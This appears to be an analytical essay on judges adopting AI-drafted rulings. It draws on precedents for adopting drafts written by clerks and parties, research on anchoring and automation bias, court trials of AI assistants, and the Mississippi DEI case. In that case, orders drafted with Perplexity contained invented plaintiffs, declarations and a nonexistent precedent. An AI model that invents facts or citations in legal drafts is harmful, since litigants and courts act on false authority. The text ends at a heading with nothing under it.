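American judges have long signed texts that other people wrote, and the legal rules depend on who the drafter is. Hardly any rules govern drafting by law clerks. A clerk may draft an entire opinion and the judge may adopt every word, but the judge alone is responsible for the result. Each judge's chambers decides how to review drafts. Henry Wingate, a federal judge in Mississippi, described his standard practice in a letter to the Senate about a draft that had not gone through it. FedScoop's *Use of Perplexity, ChatGPT behind error-ridden orders, federal judges say* quotes him as saying that every draft opinion goes through several levels of review, including tools that check citations.

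If a judge may adopt a clerk's paragraph after considering it, she may adopt a paragraph from an AI draft on the same terms. But the comparison with clerks fails when the judge reads only the draft. A clerk who writes an opinion has normally worked through the file, so at least one person at the court has considered the evidence and can explain why the draft leaves some of it out. If the judge relies on an AI draft alone, nobody at the court may have read the file.

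Magistrate judges recommend rulings to district judges under the Federal Magistrates Act, which the Supreme Court upheld in *United States v. Raddatz*. Under the 1976 version of the Act, the parties had ten days to object to a recommendation. The district judge must decide the disputed points afresh and may adopt the rest in part or send the matter back with instructions.

*Raddatz* concerned how much of this work the district judge must do in person. Raddatz, charged with illegally receiving a gun, claimed that federal agents had promised him a dismissal if he cooperated. The agents denied it. A magistrate heard the witnesses and believed the agents. The district judge read the transcript, heard the lawyers and agreed with the magistrate, without hearing any witness himself. Raddatz invoked an old principle, "The one who decides must hear". The U.S. Supreme Court rejected his argument because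 Congress had required a fresh decision, not a fresh hearing. A judge may use his sound discretion to decide how much weight the magistrate's proposal merits, as long as he makes the ultimate decision.

*Raddatz* gives some support to defenders of AI drafts, because the Court did not think that relying on someone else's findings made the decision any less the judge's own. But the judge in that case had gone through the record, so the ruling does not support a judge who reads only the draft.

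The magistrate had also watched the witnesses, which affected the judge's freedom to disagree. The Court noted that it would raise "serious questions" if a judge rejected a magistrate's findings on who was telling the truth without hearing the witnesses himself. Blackmun, who concurred, also distinguished between rejecting such a finding and adopting it. Powell, who dissented in part, would have reached a different result even though the district judge had accepted the magistrate's findings. For the majority, then, a judge was on safer legal ground agreeing with the magistrate than disagreeing. That is sensible when the person making the recommendation saw the witnesses and the judge did not. Software that has processed only a transcript has no such advantage, so a judge should face no extra hurdle in rejecting its assessment of a witness's honesty.

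In a third arrangement, the winning party's lawyers write the findings. In *Holsey v. Armour* (1982), the trial judge announced general reasons, asked the plaintiffs' lawyers to prepare detailed findings, and adopted their long document almost unchanged over the defendant's objections. The Fourth Circuit, a federal appeals court, had objected to this practice for years and did so again. LLRX's *Cut and Paste Opinions* (2015) collects this and similar disputes, all of which predate language models.

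The leading case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Anderson v. City of Bessemer City*, decided in 1985. The Fourth Circuit had scrutinised the record closely because the trial judge had adopted the winner's proposed findings. The Supreme Court held that how the judge had prepared his opinion did not justify stricter review. Even findings that a judge adopts verbatim are the court's own, and an appeal court may reverse them only if they are clearly erroneous. Before adopting the findings, the judge had announced his decision and set out a framework in a memorandum, and the losing side had used its opportunity to respond. The final findings represented the judge's own considered conclusions.

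This sequence is the closest human parallel to a decision-first workflow. One advantage of AI is that it has no client and so lacks a winning lawyer's strong incentive to resolve doubtful points in the client's favour. But the loser in *Anderson* could answer the proposed findings before they became final, whereas parties usually do not see an AI draft. The lawyers had also taken part in the trial, and a court can punish a lawyer who invents evidence.

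*Anderson* also establishes less about individual decision-making than the phrase "the court's own" suggests, because it is mainly a rule about how closely an appeal court should review findings of fact. Deferring to those findings makes sense if the trial judge weighed the evidence. If appeal courts also deferred to findings that a judge had copied unread from an AI draft, they would protect errors that nobody had considered. A mistake of fact could then be harder to correct than a mistake of law, which appeal judges consider afresh.

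### Judge Rodriguez's trial and the footnote

Few judges have compared an AI draft with a ruling of their own. Xavier Rodriguez did so after a trial over a 2021 Texas election law. The trial involved about 80 witnesses, nearly 1,000 exhibits and more than 5,000 pages of transcript. One issue was a ban on paid canvassing in the presence of mail-in ballots, and he held the ban unconstitutional. Rodriguez (2025) explains in *Judging AI* that he and his staff first wrote and published their findings on the ban in the traditional way. He then asked a tool from the company Merlin, which used the language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet, to draft findings on the same question. He kept his published ruling out of the material the software could search.

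Judge Rodriguez's first instruction asked for findings and legal conclusions on whether the ban violated free speech. The software produced twelve pages, of which two or three were relevant. The rest discussed other parts of the law and parties whom the court had already dismissed. The draft applied the same legal standard as Rodriguez had, but he suspects that it did so because the plaintiffs, who favoured that standard, had filed more briefs. If he is right, the software applied the standard for a reason that a judge could not properly rely on.

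For the second attempt, Rodriguez asked only for findings of fact and gave much more specific instructions. The software produced ten pages that impressed him, with concrete examples such as organisations that had cancelled candidate forums or reduced their canvassing. But he had told it to provide conclusions "showing how" the ban had limited the plaintiffs' speech, which assumed that it had. He acknowledges that he had to build judgments about the facts and claims into the instruction. The second draft is therefore decent evidence that software can write up a position a judge has already reached, but it provides very little evidence about whether the software would have reached that position itself. Newer models might well avoid the irrelevant pages of the first attempt, but the second instruction would still assume that the ban had limited the plaintiffs' speech.

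In the same article, Rodriguez also asked an intern and the software to summarise how voters cast a ballot from their car. The intern, who worked from one witness on one day of the trial, recorded that the process could take more than 45 minutes. The software drew on several witnesses and described the procedure in general terms, without mentioning the delay. The tasks differed, so the comparison was not fair, but it illustrates how a competent summary can omit what happened to a particular person. Rodriguez thought the intern's version would have been more useful in an actual opinion.

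He told Bloomberg Government's *Judges' AI Blunders Spark Debate on Technology Use in Courts* (2025) that the parties could have had a ruling in two months instead of the ten it took. The two months are his estimate and include time to check the draft.

In February 2026 the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, reversed his ruling. Jones (2026), writing for a three-judge panel in *La Union del Pueblo Entero v. Abbott*, said he had been wrong to strike down the ban before anyone had enforced it and to issue an injunction against state officials who were immune from suit. In a footnote to the sentence "Shoddy hypothetical analysis is not what our federalist system requires", she noted that the district judge had told the Wall Street Journal about using AI "as an adjunct to his work" on a case involving Texas election law. She conceded that "[w]hether it was this case is uncertain",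 and warned that the public must not perceive judges as outsourcing their judgment to AI.

It was this case, but the order of events does not support the suspicion. The Journal passage that Zeller reproduces in *5th Circuit Footnote Insinuates Dist. Court Judge Rodriguez Improperly Used AI* places the AI draft after the judge's opinion, as does Rodriguez's own account. Zeller, general counsel of the AI security company JetStream, openly sides with Rodriguez, but the passage he quotes is the Journal's. In eDiscovery Today's *David Horrigan Highlights the Erroneous* (2026), David Horrigan likewise objected to the footnote's insinuation that Rodriguez may have outsourced his legal judgment.

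Jones's word "adjunct" has some basis. Rodriguez's chambers used Merlin's search functions to find exhibits and testimony for drafting, and he describes an AI summary as a "launching point" for locating evidence. But using software to search a record for testimony is very different from using it to decide what the testimony proves. Rodriguez presided over the trial, reached his conclusions and published his reasons before the software drafted any findings. The Fifth Circuit considered those reasons badly wrong, but a judge can make serious errors without delegating the decision.

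His practice has changed since the experiment. In *Judging AI* he wrote that he did not use generative AI to draft orders he would file, and would not for the time being. By April 2026 he had told Wu that, in areas of law he knows particularly well, he sometimes has AI draft the ruling after he has decided. The election ruling's publication date shows that he decided that case before the AI produced its draft, but the newer rulings are published after the AI drafts them, so the parties have only his word that he decided first.

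## How strongly do AI recommendations steer the people who review them?

A judge who decides a case before she opens an AI draft gives up some of the time the draft could save her. This is worthwhile only if the draft would otherwise have influenced her. It could influence her in four ways: by giving her a starting point, by selecting the facts and issues she sees, by making it less work to agree than to disagree, and by letting her share responsibility for a mistake. Researchers have found some evidence for each, but mostly among people who reviewed something other than a draft judgment, such as a prosecutor's demand, a risk score or a checklist.

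### The draft as a starting point

The draft in the bookkeeper's case proposes 24 months in prison. Psychologists test whether such a number changes the sentence by giving people the same case with different numbers and comparing their decisions. In the experiments in *Playing dice with criminal sentences* (2006), experienced legal professionals read a sentencing demand and then chose a sentence. Their sentences moved towards the demand when it came from an irrelevant source, when the researchers told them it was random, and even when they had produced it by throwing dice. Englich and colleagues found that expertise and experience did not protect them from this effect.

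*Anchoring Effect in Legal Decision-Making* (Bystranowski, Janik and colleagues, 2021), a meta-analysis, gives a better idea of the size of the effect by pooling the results of 29 studies of legal decisions, with 8,549 participants. In studies with a control group, the anchor moved the average decision by 0.58 standard deviations. If the sentences judges gave the bookkeeper without a draft had a standard deviation of six months, an effect of that size would shift the average sentence by about three and a half months. Studies without a control group produced a larger figure, 0.91, presumably because they compare a high anchor with a low one and so measure the combined effect of both.

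Both figures may be too high. Bystranowski and colleagues found signs of publication bias, which arises when experiments that find an effect are more likely to be published than experiments that find none. *Anchoring in Economics* (Li, Maniadis and Sedikides, 2020) reports that early experiments on what people would pay for something found strong and consistent anchoring, while later ones found weaker and less consistent effects. FORRT's *Subliminal anchoring*, an entry in a catalogue of replication attempts, reports that two large replications found no anchoring by numbers that participants could not consciously perceive. That result matters less here, because a judge can read the figure in a draft.

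The average also covers very different situations. Bystranowski and colleagues found preliminary evidence that the size of the effect depends on legal expertise and on how relevant the anchor is to the case. Unlike a die roll, an AI draft may deserve some weight, but the judge cannot tell from the number alone whether 24 months reflects similar cases or only a default setting.

Research on damages suggests that people are not good at making this distinction. Decision-makers tend to award more when the plaintiff demands more, even if the evidence stays the same. Bystranowski and colleagues cite experiments in which a higher demand raised the award without making the harm seem any worse, which suggests that decision-makers were not treating the demand as a sign of greater harm.

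Psychologists also disagree about how anchors work. On one theory, the judge begins by asking whether 24 months could be right, which brings to mind the facts that support it. The breach of trust then occurs to her more easily than the early confession. Englich and colleagues found some support for this, since incriminating arguments came to mind more readily for participants who saw a high demand. On the other theory, the anchor does not change her view of the case but distorts the scale she uses to turn that view into months. Bystranowski and colleagues think the evidence favours neither. If the first theory is right, a judge cannot correct for the anchor by taking a few months off at the end, because the draft has already affected how she sees the bookkeeper.

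### The draft as a selection of facts

In the debt claim, the draft omits the €900 default fee because the software never retrieved the annex. The harm depends on how widely judges look for facts themselves. Older studies of bail suggest that many look less widely than they think. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on risk scores and judges, describes a 1975 study in which judges claimed to weigh many factors, including the charges, criminal record, employment and local ties, but appeared to rely almost exclusively on the prosecutor's recommendation. In a later experiment, a rule with only two factors best described the bail decisions of about three-quarters of the participants, and data from two British courts produced a similar result.

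If a few facts decide most cases, a draft that puts four facts on its first page could strongly influence the judge. The bail studies are only indirect evidence for this, though, because bail hearings are short and a simple rule can predict a judge's decisions without describing how she reached them.

The way software presents facts also seems to matter. In a 2024 experiment with 206 law students, Nielsen and colleagues compared AI summaries of legal complaints with AI highlighting in the original text. Highlighting cut the time students needed by 30% with no measured loss of quality, while summaries alone made them neither faster nor better, according to *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026). Someone reading a highlighted document may notice a paragraph that the software did not highlight, whereas someone reading a summary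 would have to go back to the original to find what it left out, and may see no reason to.

### Four minutes per case

The best evidence on time pressure comes from debt collection cases in Los Angeles County that court staff reviewed by hand. If a defendant does not respond to a lawsuit, the creditor can ask for a default judgment, which grants the claim without a trial. Only 6% of defendants in the county's debt collection cases respond. The creditor's request is rather like an AI draft, since it is a finished proposal that will become an order unless someone at the court finds a fault in it.

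The Los Angeles court sends as many as 30,000 of these requests a year to its staff. Worledge and colleagues, a Stanford-led team that worked with the court, estimate that a research attorney spends an average of four minutes on each. In that time the attorney has to verify more than a dozen legal requirements, in files that average about 55 pages. The team based its estimate on the number of weekly requests and the attorney hours available for them, not on timing the attorneys.

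To test how well this works, the team audited 188 cases in which the court had granted judgment to a debt buyer, a company that buys unpaid debts and collects them. Three law students independently checked each file, and the team treated the majority view on each requirement as correct. In 4% of the cases, a major defect should have prevented judgment, such as the creditor suing too late or not proving that it owned the debt. In 10%, inconsistencies should have reduced the amount. In 32%, the creditor should have corrected errors before the court granted anything. Roughly half of the cases came from a random sample of requests, and the court had not refused any of these on the grounds the team examined, although six had major defects.

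The sample included real people in a similar position to the invented borrower, who owes nothing because the lender sued too late. At the court's volume, a 4% rate would mean more than a thousand judgments a year that the court should not have granted.

A lack of time is the most likely explanation for the errors. The students who checked the files for the audit took 14.1 minutes per case on average, more than three times as long as the court's staff. The audit does not prove this explanation, since nobody gave the same attorneys more time and compared the results. It also could not have found valid requests that the court had wrongly refused, because every case in it ended in a judgment for the creditor.

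A reviewer with four minutes can read a short draft but not a 55-page file, let alone justify a different result. So even a careful reviewer will tend to agree with the draft, whether or not she trusts the software. The same time pressure is the best argument for giving her software that finds the problem for her.

### A trial with 66 law students

Worledge and colleagues built and tested such a tool. Their Default Assistant, which runs on OpenAI's GPT-4.1, handles each legal requirement separately. It retrieves the pages that seem relevant, copies out quotations or tables, and keeps only those it can find again in the original file. Then it recommends "Satisfied" or "Not Satisfied", with a short explanation and links to the passages. It does not write a judgment. When the team replaced the debtors' names with names that suggest a different race or gender, the tool's accuracy barely changed.

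Sixty-six law students took part in the trial. They received 80 minutes of training, which the researchers had designed with one of the court's attorneys, and were then randomly assigned to separate rooms. Each student reviewed 12 cases, with up to ten minutes per case. Both groups worked through the same list of requirements on a website, but only one group saw the assistant's recommendations. If time ran out, the website marked the unanswered requirements as satisfied. The researchers then compared the students' answers with the results of the audit.

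The students who used the assistant were 5.3 percentage points more accurate on average across the requirements, a relative gain of 6.0%. They were also 25.9% faster, saving 12.8 seconds per requirement. They felt slightly more confident, but that difference could easily be due to chance. The table gives the share of correct answers on each requirement.

| Requirement | Students alone | Assistant alone | Students with assistant |
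|---|---|---|---|
| Date of last payment, and claim in time | 78% | 87% | 88% |
| Balance when the original lender wrote off the debt | 86% | 94% | 95% |
| Debtor's last known address | 85% | 89% | 92% |
| Chain of ownership of the debt | 88% | 92% | 93% |
| Proof that the debtor agreed to the debt | 95% | 96% | 98% |
| Sworn declaration | 97% | 98% | 99% |
| Request consistent with the complaint | 90% | 93% | 91% |

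The students caught most of the assistant's mistakes. On six of the seven requirements, they did slightly better with the assistant than the assistant did alone, so they cannot have accepted every recommendation. But the differences were only one to three percentage points, and Worledge and colleagues did not find them statistically significant. In a few cases, spread across the requirements, students accepted a wrong recommendation on a point that students without the assistant had got right. On the last requirement in the table, the students did worse than the assistant alone, so they must also have rejected some correct advice.

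On the date of last payment, most of the improvement came from fewer false alarms. In each group, 32 of the 204 reviews of this date involved a defective case. The published rates imply that students without the assistant missed three of these defects and wrongly objected to about 42 valid cases, while students with it missed one defect and wrongly objected to about 23 valid cases. Students with the assistant caught nine of the 11 defects serious enough to prevent judgment, and those without it caught eight. The clearest gain in catching defects was on requests that did not match the complaint, where students with the assistant caught 17 of 18 and those without it caught 11.

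The Los Angeles court has the opposite weakness, since it hardly ever refuses a request. Worledge and colleagues suspect that the assistant would help more with catching defects there than it did among the suspicious students. That is plausible, but the trial did not test it. Court staff would have four minutes instead of ten, and they might use the saved time to open the linked passages or to finish sooner. They also have far more experience with these files than the students did. A four-hour study also cannot show what happens after months of use, when a reviewer who has seen hundreds of correct recommendations may stop checking them.

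### Ticking requirements and reading a draft

The trial is good evidence that people can review AI recommendations on narrow, factual requirements without automatically accepting them, but much weaker evidence that a judge can do the same with a complete draft.

A checklist makes omissions visible. If the assistant finds no proof that the creditor owns the debt, it marks that requirement "Not Satisfied", and the reviewer knows to look. By contrast, the draft in the debt claim lacks a paragraph on the default fee, and nothing in the draft shows that it is missing. The students' list of requirements may have improved their work with or without AI, because Los Angeles court staff do not have a standard list.

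Checking an answer on the list is also quick. The assistant saved the most time on facts that a reviewer would otherwise have to search many pages to find, such as the date of the last payment. Once someone has found the page, anyone can confirm the date in seconds. Confirming that a letter acknowledged a debt takes longer because the judge has to interpret the letter, and she may read it less openly after seeing the draft's interpretation. She cannot look up whether the bookkeeper should serve 24 months.

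The reasons in a draft may make a judge more likely to accept a wrong result. Worledge and colleagues cite several experiments in which free-form explanations increased people's reliance on wrong recommendations. Explanations that let people check the evidence seem more likely to reduce that reliance. A draft judgment contains both kinds, because it refers to documents and also argues for a result. Worledge and colleagues also cite research which found that a model's argument need not reflect how the model arrived at its result.

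A Polish study suggests how much answering narrow questions differs from writing a judgment. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam* (2025) tested language models on the qualifying exam for Poland's National Board of Appeal, which includes writing a judgment. None of the models wrote one that was consistent, logically sound and based on the right provisions. That includes GPT-4.1, the model behind the Default Assistant, which was right about nine times out of ten on a list of narrow questions. Yet its text was nearly indistinguishable from a professional's work, and the researchers warn that readers who are not experts may get a "false sense of legal correctness". A judge should be harder to mislead, at least in a field she knows well. The country, language and law were also different in the Polish study, and newer models may do better.

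A complete draft has one advantage over a box ticked "satisfied", which gives an expert little to disagree with. The draft sets out its reasoning, so she may recognise a step as wrong.

### Someone to share the blame

People may blame a judge if a defendant she releases commits a violent crime, but she can point to an official recommendation if she followed one. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, the economist Alex Albright studied Kentucky bail judges who received algorithmic recommendations in some cases but not in others. Recommendations to be lenient made the judges more lenient in borderline cases. Albright attributes this to the reputational cover the recommendations gave them. If so, a recommendation can change a judge's decision without changing her mind about the defendant.

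Responsibility can also reduce automation bias. In *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that people in a laboratory made fewer automation bias errors when they had to answer for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions.

An AI draft may protect a judge from blame less than a risk score does. Lawyers and reporters usually know when a court uses a risk score, but a judge cannot publicly blame a draft that nobody knows about. She might still privately feel less responsible for a decision she didn't draft. A court president who knows about the drafts may also be more forgiving of an error that the software made first. The pressure to agree would be even stronger where software records the judge's disagreement, as China's alerts about unusual outcomes may do.

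### What judges do with risk scores

Risk scores are the oldest and best-studied form of machine advice in court. They estimate how likely a defendant is to miss a hearing or commit another offence, usually from a few facts such as age, charges and criminal record. Most are simple point systems that have little in common with a language model. Researchers have had trouble finding automation bias in how people respond to these scores, which suggests that the bias is not an automatic response to anything a computer recommends.

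Virginia introduced a risk tool for sentencing in 2003, mainly to keep low-risk offenders out of prison. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, a 2024 study by Stevenson and Doleac found that Virginia's judges often departed from the tool's advice and that its influence declined over time. If judges had gradually become dependent on the tool, one would expect its influence to have grown. Stevenson and Doleac also estimated that if judges had always followed the advice, sentences would have been shorter and fewer people would have gone to prison, but reoffending would have been slightly higher.

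In the first randomised trial in a working court, in Dane County, Wisconsin, judges received a risk assessment for some pretrial decisions but not for others. Imai and colleagues (2023) and Ben-Michael and colleagues (2025) analysed 1,891 cases. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that judges who received the recommendations followed them 70% of the time, but their error rates in predicting reoffending did not differ significantly from those of judges without recommendations.

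Many of those decisions might have been the same without the tool, so the result on errors is more informative than the 70%. That result is also incomplete, because the errors judges corrected after seeing the recommendations could have offset the new ones they made. Ben-Michael and colleagues also found that the tool's recommendations, taken alone, had a higher error rate than the judges' decisions and were unnecessarily harsh about cash bail. If the judges had always followed the tool, their decisions would probably have been worse.

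A field trial may also underestimate how much judges would defer to a tool once a court adopts it everywhere. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) sets out a model in which a judge becomes more responsive to recommendations as she receives them in a larger share of her cases. This behavioural assumption needs testing, but if it is right, each AI draft would influence a judge more if every file had one than if only half did.

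Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that risk scores have had modest effects at most and that the evidence does not suggest over-reliance. Laboratory studies support this conclusion. In one, participants changed their prediction in only 7% of cases after seeing the algorithm's advice. These results are evidence against the assumption that judges will sign whatever a machine produces.

The most likely explanation is that a risk score does much less of the judge's work than a draft does. It gives her a starting point and perhaps some protection from blame, but she still has to read the file and write any reasons herself, so ignoring the score takes little extra work. The Virginia and Dane County results are therefore reassuring about judges' response to advice alone, but they do not show how judges respond when the advice also saves an hour of writing.

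### When judges depart from the advice

Judges can depart from sound advice for bad reasons, so a high rate of departures is not necessarily good. In Virginia, defendants' age, marital status and employment predicted more lenient departures, while Black defendants tended to receive longer sentences than the tool's advice implied. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi think bias against an outside group may explain the difference. Albright found a similar problem in an earlier paper on Kentucky, *If You Give a Judge a Risk Score* (2019). A 2011 law had made release without cash bail the default for defendants with low or moderate risk scores. Judges overrode that default more often for Black defendants with moderate scores than for similar white defendants.

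Angelova and colleagues (2025), also in Dyevre and Shahvaroughi's review, studied 62 bail judges and found that a minority used their discretion to make better decisions than the algorithm. These judges were much less likely to release defendants in cases with aggravating circumstances or a violent charge. The judges who did worse than the algorithm tended to jail people who had an address in another state, although this is a weak predictor of misconduct before trial. Both groups looked beyond the algorithm's score, but they acted on different facts. The sample is small, so these findings are suggestive at best.

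People may also be more likely to follow advice that fits their prior beliefs, which Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc (2022) call selective adherence. In *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision-Making*, they report three experiments in the Netherlands that compared advice from an algorithm with the same advice from a human expert. Participants did not follow the algorithm more than the expert. In an experiment with 904 people, they were more willing to follow advice that matched a stereotype about a group, whichever source it came from. This pattern did not appear in a further experiment with 1,345 civil servants. That experiment took place soon after a scandal over a discriminatory algorithm in the Dutch childcare benefits system, which may have made officials more careful.

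Laux and Ruschemeier cite this work as a demonstration of automation bias, but it is better evidence that people do not defer to machines more than to other sources of advice. It does not show how far people defer to advice in general. Selective adherence would also be hard to detect in a court. A judge who believes that debtors usually make excuses would readily accept the finding that the borrower acknowledged his debt, but would check a finding in his favour more closely. Because she would accept some drafts and reject others, she would appear to be judging independently.

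### A chatbot for 1,559 judges

The largest experiment with sitting judges and generative AI comes from Pakistan. In *Courts of Tomorrow*, Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash (2026) worked with the country's judiciary to test JudgeGPT, a chatbot that combines OpenAI's GPT-4 models with about 129,000 Pakistani rulings and statutes. The chatbot is unrelated to the paper of the same name on Brazil's courts. The researchers randomly divided 1,559 trial judges into three groups. The largest group, of 1,197, received the chatbot and six evening lectures on using it, including how to verify its answers. A second group of 180 received the chatbot and a general course on technology and law, and the remaining 182 took only the general course.

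These judges work under heavy pressure. Before the experiment, the average judge decided 115 cases a month and spent about 16 hours a week on legal research and writing, or roughly 37 minutes per decision.

Districts with more trained judges resolved more cases. For a district in the middle of the range, where about a fifth of the judges in the analysis had received the chatbot and the training, the estimated gain is 1,848 cases a year, or 6.3%. The rate of appeals did not rise and may have fallen slightly. The researchers also had a language model compare opinions each judge wrote before and after the experiment began. The model picked the later opinion in about 59% of comparisons for judges with the chatbot and the special training, and 42% for judges without the chatbot.

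This evidence on productivity is encouraging, but it does not show whether judges accepted bad drafts. A litigant who does not know that a chatbot misread his letter has no special reason to appeal. The figures also cover only appeals within the district courts during the first year, and decisions by the higher courts will take much longer. The comparison of opinions is a reasonable measure of writing, since the language model agreed with the pooled view of two Pakistani lawyers 70.6% of the time, and the lawyers agreed with each other 73% of the time. But a language model may rate text higher because another language model has polished it, and the comparison was not designed to check the opinions against the evidence in the files.

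In the chat records, nearly 60% of the judges' requests were for information about law or procedure. In about a fifth, the judge seemed to have already reached a conclusion and wanted help with the text. In another fifth, judges asked the chatbot to assess the right decision, supply the reasoning, or write an opinion or order without much input of their own. Of these three uses, Brazil's rules would forbid at least the first.

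The share of cases may differ from the one-fifth share of requests, because a judge might send thirty requests about one case and none about the next. The records also don't show what judges did with the answers. Still, judges regularly asked software for the substance of a ruling, even though they had heard repeated warnings about errors and knew that the decision was theirs to make. The training seems to have helped. Judges who received it used the chatbot more for improving and summarising text and less for open-ended legal questions, and they were more inclined to decide first and then ask for a text.

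### Judges, drafts, and judges reading drafts

The evidence about judges is fairly good. Numbers influence their decisions, though perhaps less than the published averages suggest, and judges often disregard risk scores. Research on AI drafts goes out of date faster, because a test of one model is weak evidence about its successor, and most of it concerns the quality of the text rather than how readers respond.

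There is very little research on judges reading drafts. The Los Angeles trial measured whether reviewers caught errors, but the reviewers were students working through a checklist. In Pakistan, judges used AI in real cases, but nobody measured whether they caught its errors. Liu and Li's experiment involved judges, but it came from a decision-first court and its results were mixed.

A direct test would give judges complete case files, some with an AI draft and some without. A few drafts would contain a planted error, such as the misread letter, and a few would leave out something important, such as the annex with the default fee. The researchers would compare how often the judges in each group reached the right result and how long they took. No one appears to have published such an experiment. Without one, there is no direct evidence for Hochman's claim that a tentative ruling greatly influences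 the judge, or for the assurance that judges will correct the software's mistakes.

Worledge and colleagues are planning a year-long study with the Los Angeles court. It should show whether people still check the assistant's recommendations after months of use, although the assistant will still recommend "Satisfied" or "Not Satisfied" rather than draft judgments.

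## What happens when a judge signs a draft that nobody checked?

Several judges have issued faulty drafts in real cases. The best documented is *Jackson Federation of Teachers v. Fitch*, in which the judge issued an order full of invented facts. Fifteen months later, in October 2026, a federal appeals court took the case away from him.

### Two restraining orders in Mississippi

In April 2025 Mississippi passed House Bill 1193, which restricts diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) programmes in public schools and universities. Teachers, students, parents and organisations sued, arguing that the law violated their freedom of speech and was too vague. On 20 July Henry Wingate, the federal judge whose review practice came up earlier, granted a temporary restraining order. This short emergency order stopped the state from enforcing the law until he could consider the case more fully.

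According to Arrington's *Federal appeals court takes state DEI case away from Judge Henry Wingate* (2026), the order named eleven plaintiffs who had never joined the case, including a student union and the state library association. It attributed to the law four phrases it does not contain, including "critical race theory". It also relied on sworn declarations from four people who appear nowhere in the record, and stated without evidence that three institutions had already cancelled programmes because of the law.

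Lawyers on both sides noticed the errors, and the state's lawyers consulted the plaintiffs and asked for a correction two days later, according to Magnolia Tribune's *Motion filed to correct errant federal order blocking Mississippi's anti-DEI law* (2025). On 23 July the court replaced the order on the public docket with a corrected version that carried the original date. The state then asked the court to restore the first version to the docket, marked as superseded. Wingate refused, called the errors "clerical", and ruled that the court had no obligation to explain them, as Katherine Smith reported in *Mississippi Judge Won't Explain TRO Errors In Suit Over DEI* (2025).

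The corrected order cited a decision called *Cousins v. School Board of City of Norfolk*, which does not exist. *5th Circuit reassigns Mississippi DEI case after judge's orders cite fabricated parties* (Robinson, 2026) reports that Mississippi Today, a local news site, publicly questioned the citation that same month. In August Wingate nevertheless incorporated the corrected order into a preliminary injunction that blocked parts of the law until a final judgment. The appeals court took up the false citation at a hearing on 31 August 2026. An invented case is about the easiest error to find, since anyone can search for its name, yet this one stood for thirteen months in a lawsuit that reporters and a Senate committee were following.

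### The judge's explanation

Wingate gave a senator the explanation he had refused to give the state. In a letter of 6 October 2025, Grassley (2025), who chairs the Senate Judiciary Committee, listed the errors in the first order and asked about AI. Wingate (2025) replied that a law clerk had used Perplexity, an AI search and writing tool, as a "foundational drafting assistant" to pull together public information from the docket. He said his chambers had then docketed an early draft by mistake, before its usual review, and blamed "a lapse in human oversight". By "clerical", he explained, he had meant a failure to confirm certain information, not an error in the core legal reasoning or the result. He said he had removed the order so that nobody, particularly a litigant without a lawyer, would cite it in a later case.

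This explanation is believable for the first order but does little to explain the second. Wingate's chambers knew the draft contained made-up material when they prepared the corrected version, which still cited a case that does not exist. He does not mention that citation in his letter. He also did not tell Grassley whether he had read the first draft before it went out under his name, or whether he had decided to block the law before the clerk opened Perplexity.

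The plaintiffs' defence of the order depends on Judge Wingate having decided to grant it himself. Vance and Bose report in *Federal appeals court weighs Mississippi DEI ban* (2026) that at the August hearing Judge Jerry Smith asked the plaintiffs' lawyer, Rob McDuff, whether using false information from AI was a serious matter. McDuff agreed that it was, but said "it's not as if AI told Judge Wingate to grant" the order. If Wingate had already made up his mind before the order was drafted, the decision was his own, and his chambers were using a decision-first workflow with very bad checking. No public information establishes whether he had made up his mind by then.

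The state's motion discredited several of the reasons in Wingate's order, which made the correction a test of whether he had held them. He issued a corrected order with the same result a day later, and he maintained that the invented claims had played no part in his reasoning. If so, the first order gave the public reasons that were not his. Otherwise, he should have explained why the order still stood without them.

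### Legal errors and AI errors

On 22 October 2026 a Fifth Circuit panel vacated (annulled) the injunction and sent the case to a different district judge. The legal errors alone would probably have been enough to undo the injunction, though most headlines were about AI.

The main error concerned *Moody v. NetChoice*, a 2024 Supreme Court decision on First Amendment challenges to an entire law. A court must first work out everything the law covers. It may then block the whole law only if the unconstitutional applications substantially outweigh the constitutional ones. Judge Smith, who wrote the Fifth Circuit's opinion, found that Wingate had disregarded this test. *Appeals Court Allows Mississippi Ban On DEI, Removes Judge Over AI Use* (Stieber, 2026) quotes Smith's complaint that Wingate simply assumed a violation because the plaintiffs believed that certain books and programmes were "on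 the chopping block". *October's Dishonorable Judicial Conduct Award Goes to a DEI Judge* (PJ Media, 2026) quotes the panel's holding that Wingate had also got the law on injunctions "completely backwards".

A judge can make all of these mistakes without AI. Wingate's admission covers only the first restraining order, and nobody has published evidence that software produced the legal analysis in the injunction. Judge Smith nevertheless wrote that the district court, "or perhaps, being charitable, its AI agent", had manipulated the law to serve a policy agenda. His remark attributes to software an error that may well have been the judge's.

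*Fitch* therefore leaves open what an appeals court should do with an order that applies the law correctly but rests partly on invented facts. *5th Circ. Judge Hints Court Order With AI Errors Can't Stand* (Brewer, 2026) reports that one judge raised a related question at the hearing, when he asked whether the panel could be confident that the made-up citations had not influenced Wingate. The panel did not need an answer, because the injunction failed anyway.

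The panel had to justify the change of judge, which the Fifth Circuit rarely orders. Under one of its tests, the court considers whether the original judge would have substantial difficulty setting aside views based on findings that turned out to be wrong, whether a new judge would protect the appearance of justice, and whether the benefit outweighs the duplicated work. On the first point, the panel reasoned that after such an embarrassment, a judge might understandably want to prove that his original view had been right (extracts in National Law Review, 2026). That worry is sensible, and it would apply equally to a judge who had invented the facts himself.

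The panel imposed no sanction and did not decide whether the law is constitutional. Judge Catharina Haynes joined only the final paragraph, which orders that a new judge take the case, so only two of the three judges supported the harshest passages. The plaintiffs lost their injunction and must now argue before the new judge, although they had no part in drafting the faulty order and had helped to get it corrected. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Federal appeals court clears way for Mississippi schools to enforce DEI ban* (2026), they had several weeks to ask for a rehearing before the law could take effect.

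### Failures in New Jersey, Chubut, Georgia and California

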